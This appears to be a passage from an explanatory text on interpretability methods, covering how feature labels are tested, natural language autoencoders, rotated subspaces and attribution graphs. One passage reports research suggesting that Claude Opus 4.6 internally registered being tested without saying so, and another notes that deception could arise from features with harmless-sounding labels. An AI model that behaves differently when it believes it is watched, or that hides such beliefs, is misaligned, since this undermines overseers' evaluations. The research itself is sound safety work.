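If researchers try an ablation on the wrong inputs and nothing changes, that is weak evidence that the network does not use the ablated unit. The rectangle detector described earlier computes r = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 3). On a picture with two right angles, c₁ and c₂ are 1 and the others are 0, so r is 0, and it stays at 0 if researchers set c₁ to 0. On a picture with four right angles, the same ablation lowers r from 1 to 0. The network does use c₁, although many of c₁'s activations have no effect. To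 refute the claim that a network uses what a label says, researchers must find no effect on inputs where the label implies one. Even then, another unit may carry the same information, so that removing either one alone changes nothing.

A successful ablation can also mislead, since damage to many parts of a network will make it worse at something. Researchers therefore need to be able to predict from the label which abilities the ablation will leave intact as well as which it will impair.

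Steering tests how a feature affects the model's output, which may not match what activates the feature. A feature might respond to mentions of a bridge without making the model write about bridges, or the reverse. Researchers also often steer with activations far higher than any text produces, so the result may depend on dormant directions, which play no part in normal computation.

Even a clean result supports only a limited conclusion. If changing a feature changes how often a model refuses, then according to Joshi and colleagues, one can conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the feature is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

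### A worked interchange intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, illustrate the interchange intervention with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with Y + 1. Suppose someone has labelled a feature "the year in the prompt". They take the feature's activation from a source input, such as the prompt with 1987, and insert it while the model runs on a base input, such as the prompt with 2023. If the label is right, the model should now answer 1988 instead of 2024. In general, for a base b and a source s, the label predicts that

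(output on b, with the feature set to its activation on s) = (output on s)

The accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. The feature could, however, carry only the last two digits of the year, while the rest of the network supplies the century.

| Base year | Source year | Answer after the swap | Prediction of "the year" | Prediction of "the last two digits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2001 | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
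| 2023 | 1987 | 2088 | 1988 | 2088 |
| 1912 | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | 1988 |
| 1912 | 2001 | 1902 | 2002 | 1902 |

"The year" is right in two of four cases, and "the last two digits" in all four. If the researchers had paired only years from the same century, both labels would have been 100% accurate. High accuracy therefore supports a label only over alternatives that give different predictions for the tested pairs.

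The score also has to be compared with what a feature with no effect would score. In this table that is 0%, because the model would go on answering 2024 or 1913. In a task with two equally common answers, such as "same" and "different", it would be 50%, because half of all random pairs have the same correct answer for base and source. Testing only pairs where the answer should change avoids this inflated score.

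### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the labels that Bills and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, so these were supposed to be the best labels.

The observational test treated a label as the claim that a neuron is active on every string that fits the label and on no others. A language model listed 20 words or phrases for each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the label. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fitted its label, and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence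 but active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Labels with higher simulation scores did no better on this test (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly to be expected, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a string fitted a label from several neurons at once. The accuracies below are F1 scores, which combine the two percentages above and equal 1 for a perfect match. The probes scored 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 neurons chosen at random. Huang and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that they had already included most of the relevant neurons. But because the random group did almost as well, being able to decode a concept from a group of neurons is weak evidence that those neurons in particular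 represent it.

The intervention test swapped a neuron's activation between inputs in tasks such as one about years. It found little to no causal effect, and no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output.

This was a demanding test, because a single neuron out of about 300,000 had to change the model's answer by itself. Failure refutes a label that describes the neuron as the place where the model stores the year, but the neuron could still be one of many that contribute. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure is spread over many neurons. They also doubt that English is precise enough for labels, since even "between 2000 and 2003" leaves unclear whether 2003 is included.

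Later experiments on other kinds of features have had more success. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe one by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and activated a "California" feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento", as one would predict from the labels. The features, however, came from a second network trained to imitate the model, though the answer came from the model itself.

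Such results do not seem typical of SAE units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work in which simpler methods often steered models better than SAE units did. They also note that Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with random, frozen parts did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. A successful edit alone therefore does not show that training the SAE found the right unit.

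### When a feature detects one thing and promotes another

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. "Business competition" is a good input label and "war" a good output label, but neither describes the whole feature. Together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in contexts where phrases such as "trade war" or "bidding war" fit.

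They compared the usual labels, which a language model writes from activating texts, with output labels, which are based on a feature's effects. One way to get an output label is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest logits. The other way, which takes more compute, is to amplify the feature on 32 random prompts and see which tokens' logits change most.

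The comparison covered about 12,000 features, including SAE units and neurons, in four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random others and collected 12 short texts for each. They then asked a language model which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

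Input labels and output labels each did better on the matching test, in some cases by 15–30%. Labels that combined all three sources of information did best on both tests, except in one model, where a more elaborate input method did slightly better on the input test.

This result follows partly from the design, since one of the output methods amplifies features just as the output test does. Both tests are also lenient. An output label only has to fit the feature's texts better than it fits two random sets, so a label that is much too broad can still pass. But the comparison shows that what activates a feature is often a poor guide to what the feature does. Output labels can also help with features that are never active in a researcher's corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to find the first known inputs that activate some SAE units.

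An output label assumes that a feature does roughly the same thing each time, and Hoang and colleagues tested this assumption. They removed the same active SAE unit in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. If z is the list of SAE activations in context c, D the decoder and zⱼ the activation of unit j, the effect of the unit is

Δⱼ(c) = logits from D(z without zⱼ) − logits from D(z)

Both terms use the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors do not count as effects of the unit. The researchers did this on Gemma 2 2B for three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 units. Few units changed the logits in one consistent direction.

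They explain the variation by distinguishing value-like features from pointer-like ones. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris could play the same role whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies. In one of their tasks, a sequence of random words occurs twice, and during the second occurrence the model has to predict the next word by finding where the current word appeared before and repeating the word that followed it. This operation is the same in every prompt, although the word to repeat changes.

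Looking for the tokens that a pointer-like feature promotes can miss its effect. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers the logit of the correct word by 2 in each of 100 prompts. The correct word is different in each prompt, and no other logits change. Averaged over the prompts, each of the 100 words loses only 0.02. The label "copies the word that came next last time" would predict the effect in every prompt.

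The measured effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered, while those of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions, though rarely within one. Some of this contrast may come from how the features were selected. Hoang and colleagues chose value-like features because intervening on them as a group could change which country the model associated with a city. They chose pointer-like features for being repeatedly active when the model did a task correctly.

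A label such as "copying" has to predict the specific change in each context, as "the last two digits" did for each pair of years. Scattered effects are not evidence for the label, because a feature with no coherent role would also have them.

### Descriptions written by a model

The labels discussed so far each describe one feature, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation pattern in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built NLAs for several of its Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

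An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation pattern h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a pattern ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

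FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean pattern)

A perfect reconstruction would give 1, and theirs reached 0.6–0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of texts, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. Without this preparation, some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

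The verbalizer also generates its words partly at random, so it can give the same activation pattern different descriptions on different runs, whereas a label map gives each pattern exactly one value. Its factual claims about the text are often wrong. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's plausibility figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people or things in it, and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

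The researchers tested whether the model uses what the descriptions mention by editing one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting patterns to the model's activations at the line break. When they added this difference at high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

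This might only show that adding a "mouse" direction makes a model output the word "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain that way. A user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains code that rewards even ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The resulting change to the activations made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The edit did not include the answer, so the direction seems to have affected something the model uses to choose its answer.

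### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation pattern, not that it is right about what the pattern does. They imagine a state described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can use the first part to work out which pattern to produce. The second part is a claim about the pattern's role, and a false claim in its place could score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar pattern.

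Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect the same order if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text's subject, since true claims are usually the closest. If it rewarded truth, the share of false claims should have fallen during training, but it stayed roughly the same. The experiment also tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

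Their argument is correct about what the score measures, but they go too far in concluding that it is "completely insensitive" to claims about a pattern's role. They concede in a footnote that such claims can change the reconstruction, as changing "rewarded" to "penalized" did. In that case the NLA helped to test the claim because the edited description supplied a direction for the intervention, but the evidence came from the change in the model's behaviour.

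The problem is more serious when nobody knows what the right answer is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this belief in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it in words. The measure rose when researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial the prompt looks would behave the same way. The experiments are evidence that some state distinguishes tests from normal use, but they don't show whether "belief that this is a test" is the right label for it.

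NLAs can also supply labels for individual SAE units. In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher took 40 random units for the language model Gemma 3 27B and found the five passages that most activated each one. A language model then wrote two labels for each unit, one from the passages and one from an NLA's descriptions of the activation patterns those passages produced. On new passages, the two kinds of label scored about equally on detection and fuzzing, both close to chance.

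We can conclude little about NLAs from this equality, because the ordinary labels failed too, although such labels do much better in larger studies. Five passages may have been too few. One unit activated most strongly on texts about selling through the website Redbubble. The ordinary label named Redbubble and the NLA label described e-commerce guides, but neither fitted a software release note and an article about a forest bandit, which activated the unit only slightly less. The test cannot rank the labels when all the scores are near chance. These tests also measured only how well the labels matched the inputs.

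### Are the model's own words less external?

An NLA's descriptions still depend on an observer's interpretation, even though a copy of the model writes them, because the reconstruction score does not determine what the words mean. Suppose someone swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything the verbalizer wrote, then swapped them back before passing the text to the reconstructor. Every reconstruction would be the same, and so would the score, but the descriptions of cats would now use the word "dog".

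Two things outside the score make such a swap unlikely. Both parts start as copies of a model that already associates "dog" with dogs, which could be called the model's own understanding of the words. The early training also links activation patterns to ordinary descriptions, using Claude's summaries, which are an outside reader's guesses from the text alone about what the model is thinking.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much depends on those guesses. The researchers trained NLAs for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used false descriptions written by Claude in the early training of one of them. After full training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. Another Claude model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

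Reconstruction training had raised the first figure from 0.08% but lowered the second from 21%. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that descriptions became more informative over training. Both findings can be true, because a description can carry more information about an activation pattern while making more false statements about the text.

The false descriptions were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained with only the final paragraph of each normal description, the part about the last token, still reached 0.67. A small true part may therefore have identified the pattern while the rest was wrong, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. Training did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every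 initial description, it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping to distinguish one pattern from another. A false statement can help if it varies with the text.

These results may not hold at larger scale, because they come from one small model with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used, and even its normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. But they show that an NLA can reconstruct activations well and still describe them badly, and that the outside reader's early guesses have a lasting effect on what it writes.

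So a description in the model's own words needs the same tests as any other label. Šekrst and Geld compare such descriptions to people's explanations of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew the reasons were wrong because they had a separate record of the choice.

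An intervention can provide the separate evidence for an NLA. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing only the part of a description that makes a claim about the pattern's role. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support that claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the edited claim implies. For test awareness, they could compare a description that mentions a belief about being tested with one that mentions only an artificial-looking prompt. The belief description would gain support over its rival if the two edits changed the model's behaviour differently, and in the way each description implies.

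## Do circuit explanations work when a concept is spread over many units?

Huang and colleagues suspected that labels for single neurons failed in GPT-2 XL because the important structure is spread over many neurons. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and also Paul Smolensky, had already described distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a key lesson of that period's research is that gradient descent tends to produce such overlapping codes in a network's intermediate layers.

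In a distributed representation, each unit helps represent several concepts. This makes unit-by-unit labels unreliable, just as it makes polysemantic neurons hard to label, and an experimenter who changes one unit changes several concepts at once. This can happen even without superposition, when there are as many units as concepts.

### When a rotation is enough

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with only two concepts and two units. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are

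h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

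With a threshold of 0.3, the label "the first input is 1" is right for h₁ on all four inputs, but it is wrong about h₁'s role in the network. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but give h₁ the value it takes on (1, 1). If the label were right about h₁'s role, the network would behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". The sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false".

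This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of inputs, so the label has an interchange accuracy of 94%. Even among the four pairs where the answer should change, the label's prediction is correct for three. A researcher who tested a few pairs could easily miss the problem.

We can remove the problem without changing the network by rotating the axes we use to describe its hidden layer back. The combinations y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ always equal x₁ and x₂, respectively. If we swap y₁ instead of h₁, all 16 pairs come out as predicted. The label "the first input is 1" now applies to a direction, and the circuit consists of two directions and an AND.

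In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2, looks for it by gradient descent. Researchers first write down an algorithm that they think the network implements. They then take the activation pattern h on one input and h′ on another, and compute

new pattern = R⁻¹( m ⊙ Rh′ + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh )

Here R is the rotation, m is a list with 1 for each coordinate to replace and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until the network's output after this swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

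In the original version, researchers choose how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns this number. Not every dimension has to belong to a variable. Grant and colleagues describe a version with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study, so this activity needs no label.

### The trained equality task

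Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on the same-or-different task, using random vectors as objects. Unlike the hand-built network for this task, it had no units that anyone had designed to compare a pair. It solved the task perfectly, including on vectors it had not seen in training. They then tested three hypotheses about what the network computes on the way to its answer. These are the best interchange accuracies for the first hidden layer, where guessing would give about 0.50:

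| Hypothesised variables | Rotated directions | Neuron groups, by search | Neuron groups closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The first row supports the algorithm that psychologists had proposed for this task, but only if its variables correspond to directions. The last row shows that the method can reject a hypothesis. The researchers also tried to split the subspace for "the first pair is equal" into parts that identify the individual objects, but accuracy stayed near chance, so the subspace seems to encode whether the objects are equal rather than which objects they are.

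The gap between 1.00 for the rotations and 0.60 for the neurons is weaker evidence than it looks. The search covered only blocks of neighbouring neurons, and it missed the groups that scored 0.73. The rotations were also scored on the same data used to find them, and their scores are the best of three runs. Still, none of the neuron groups came close to a perfect score.

A second experiment shows that a label can be in doubt even when it gets a perfect score. A version of BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". Rotated directions in one layer matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an accuracy of 1.00, meaning that the label predicted the result of every swap. But the researchers could also split this subspace into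 one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network had apparently stored the two words at this point but not yet computed how they were related, so the label placed the comparison too early in the circuit.

The search can also find structure that training did not create. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights that performed at chance on the equality task. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer, unless researchers compare it with the score for a random network of the same size.

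### When a concept needs a plane

Some concepts can't be represented along a single direction. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. The projection onto the Monday direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so Tuesday and Sunday can't be distinguished by this projection alone. Projections onto two directions together give the angle around the circle, which identifies the day.

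Researchers can then label the plane as a whole, using a label map that returns the day nearest to the angle. This also resolves the contradiction in the earlier example of five weekdays in two dimensions, which arose because each direction had its own label. The map returns one day for each pattern, except at the centre and exactly halfway between two days.

Any two directions span a plane, so researchers need a test for whether a plane is one feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that either vary independently, as the paper suggests latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, as with separate directions for different dog breeds. A circle cannot be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most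 two values. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the paper also measures how close a feature comes to being reducible.

To find such features, they grouped SAE units whose decoder directions were similar, and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. This produced circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. A label like "Monday" may be correct for one unit in such a group, but the order of the days appears only in the group as a whole.

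The choice of parts affects how complicated a circuit looks. Suppose a circuit adds between zero and six days to a starting day. If it has a separate unit for each day and each number, it needs a rule for each of the 49 combinations. If it represents the days as points on a circle, adding a day means turning by about 51 degrees, so one rule covers every case. Engels and colleagues report interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as evidence that the models use such circles for arithmetic with days and months.

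That conclusion is now less certain. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute the answer. They report that Llama solves such problems with base-10 addition. If so, "day of the week" may correctly label what the plane encodes, but "adds days by rotation" is wrong about the circuit.

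### Do the points between the days mean anything?

Researchers have reported many other curved structures, including a helix for numbers and shapes for places, times and a model's beliefs. They usually fit a smooth curve through a limited number of observed points, so the curve also passes through patterns that nobody has observed. Those patterns might also have meanings. For example, a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since phrases such as "early morning" moved the pattern slightly towards the previous day.

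Gupta and colleagues tested this idea by fitting a curve through the average patterns for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. In an early layer, they moved the activation at the weekday's token steadily around the curve and measured how the output changed. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they had intervened close to the output, where little computation remains. When Gupta and colleagues intervened there, they also found a smoother response.

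They then looked for inputs that would produce patterns between the days. Clock times moved the pattern by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In prompts where the model had to predict an hour, moving the pattern halfway to the next day changed the prediction by about a minute at most. A change of equal size in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but mostly outside the plane.

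Sentences that left the day uncertain did not produce patterns in the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the pattern stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. When both days were equally likely, the pattern was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. On this evidence, the angle indicates a day and the distance from the centre indicates something like confidence. The label map should assign days to seven regions around the circle and leave the gaps between them without a value.

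Across thousands of ordinary web excerpts ending in a weekday, patterns for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so a map that returns the nearest day could give the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and found that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven patterns together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. The label therefore fits a pattern's position relative to where the other days would be in the same context, rather than its absolute position in the plane.

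Days of the week take only seven values, so this result may not carry over to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. Gupta and colleagues also caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably a weak response to small changes identifies naturally occurring patterns. Their evidence from clock times and web text does not depend on this test being reliable.

### When the code is not linear

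Directions and planes are linear subspaces, so researchers can isolate them with a rotation. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code whose parts no rotation can separate. They trained recurrent networks, which read input one token at a time and update a single hidden state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks used a similar code for every position and distinguished the positions by its magnitude.

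Decimal notation works in a similar way. Let A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and multiply each successive symbol by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence C, A, B becomes

3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 3.12

One number now stores three symbols, and no weighted sum can pick out the middle one. We can still change the middle symbol from A to B by adding 0.1, and we can read it by removing the 3 and looking at the largest digit that remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because we read it by peeling off layers.

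The real networks use vectors instead of single digits. To replace symbol A with B at position j, the researchers add

s(j) · (e_B − e_A)

to the hidden pattern, where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the symbols and s(j) is a learned scale for the position. They compared this with distributed alignment search, which they used to look for a separate linear subspace for each symbol's position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. An intervention counted as successful only if the network then produced the whole intended sequence.

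| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per neighbouring pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A researcher who assumed that every concept has a linear subspace would have concluded that the 48-unit network does not store the symbols separately, although it repeats 95% of sequences correctly. The search method does not seem to be at fault, because it succeeded on a small network of a different design that solved the task. The onion intervention also works on the larger networks, which have linear subspaces for each position, so its success does not show that the onion code is the only correct description.

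A label such as "the second symbol is A" can still be well defined here. In the decimal example, it covers the numbers that begin 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1. These numbers form separate intervals on a line, but a label map can assign them all the same value. The label attaches to a digit, which is the result of a decoding procedure. The parts of the circuit are then the symbols at each position and the rule for reading and replacing them.

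Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss still more abstract cases, in which an operation that puts the system into the state of representing a concept, rather than a set of activation patterns, represents that concept. Their theory of implementation therefore depends on which changes of coordinates researchers allow. Some restriction is necessary, because with unrestricted maps almost any algorithm might fit. They also reported in 2025 that nobody had found a non-linear code playing such a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Onion codes are a proven possibility, but there is little reason yet to expect them in the models that most labels describe.

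### Attribution graphs and how much they cover

Distributed alignment search can only test an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. developed at Anthropic in 2025, do not require researchers to start with one. The experiment on Dallas, Texas and Austin came from this work.

The method replaces distributed representations with another code. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers substitute the transcoder for those blocks to get a "replacement model", then draw a graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder units and possible next words, and its edges measure how much each node contributes to later ones.

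The transcoder never reproduces the blocks exactly, so the graph also needs error nodes that supply whatever is missing on that prompt. These nodes affect the output like any others, but they have no label. A graph for one short prompt can contain thousands of features even after pruning, so researchers group features that seem to play the same role and give each group a label such as "Texas". By one estimate, this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

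Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes through features and never through an error node. The completeness score is the share of influence arriving at each node that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that matter more for the output. An informal 2025 experiment computed both scores for five short prompts, using a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. It also computed them for the labelled groups alone, treating every other feature as an error node.

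| Features included | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| All features in the graph | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Features in labelled groups | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence at each of three steps comes from features, only 0.9³, or 73%, passes through features all the way. On these prompts, a little over half of the influence passed only through labeled parts. The prompts were simple and the model was small, so the figures are weak evidence about longer tasks or larger models.

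The scores also do not test the labels. When the researcher grouped the same features by two other methods, the scores hardly changed, because they depend on which features are included and not on how they are grouped. Renaming the "Texas" group "California" would not change the scores either. An intervention such as Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California would expose the wrong label.

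A group's label may also apply to very few prompts. When the researcher changed the city in the prompt, about 64% of the features carried over, ranging from 80–92% in early layers to at most about 50% in late layers. A label derived from one graph needs testing on other prompts before it can serve as a general description of a feature.

### Structure in the data, or in the model?

Any method that breaks down a single layer's activations without examining what the network does with them may find features of the activations that are not features of the model. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE could assign a unit to each stretch of the curve. Every unit could have an accurate input label, but the labels would describe a regularity that the network never uses.

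The weekday circle shows that this is a practical concern. Gupta and colleagues cite recent work in which regularities in the training data were enough to produce geometric arrangements like this one. A circle in the activations is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has a circuit that computes by moving around it.

An SAE can also learn units that are larger than the network's own parts. Suppose a network represents colour and shape by separate directions, and later layers read each independently. If the objects are red and blue squares and circles, an SAE can reconstruct each object with one active unit by learning "red square", "red circle" and so on. Separate units for colour and shape would need two active units per object, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined units, just as it favoured absorbing "starts with S" into "short". The label "red square" correctly describes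 the inputs, but the combined units complicate the circuit explanation. With ten colours and ten shapes there would be 100 units, and a part of the network that responds only to red would have ten incoming edges instead of one.

In a harder hypothetical case, two sets of parts are both correct. Imagine that a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Another reads the size direction, whether the text is about an elephant or a house. The animal directions and the attribute directions each fully account for the activation pattern, so adding both would count everything twice. The size circuit has up to 1,000 small connections if the parts are animals, and the elephant circuit has 50 if the parts are attributes. "Elephant" and "large" may both be correct labels, but no single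 set of parts makes both circuits simple.

Researchers don't know how often this happens in real models, but the possibility weakens the assumption that a layer has one correct dictionary. Distributed alignment search avoids part of the problem because it selects directions by their effects on the output and can select different ones for different tasks. But it finds only the variables in the researcher's hypothesis.

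### Computation without a labelled part

Another objection is that some of a network's knowledge may have no corresponding feature. Even when a feature exists, its role may have no simple description in terms of inputs or outputs. For example, a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a loop is essential to the program, but it does not stand for anything in the text the program processes. A researcher who knows only which texts activate such a feature would struggle to label it, but someone who understood the loop would see its role clearly.

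The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can also know something tacitly, without any part that represents it. A chess program may choose one move over another because, in the hundreds of continuations it searched, that move led to better positions. This is the reason for the choice made by the program as a whole, but there may be no activation that could be labeled with it. Similarly, a network might follow the rule for how knights move through many small tendencies, with no feature for the rule.

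This objection is a reason not to infer that a model lacks something just because no feature is labelled for it. If researchers labelled every feature in a model and found none for deception, the model might still behave deceptively through the combined effect of features with harmless-sounding labels. The objection does not refute any particular label, and there is good evidence that models represent many concepts explicitly.

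### Sparse circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers need to replace neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring a feed-forward block's output, after the block has mixed its neurons' activations together and the axes have no special status. When they measured the neurons before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

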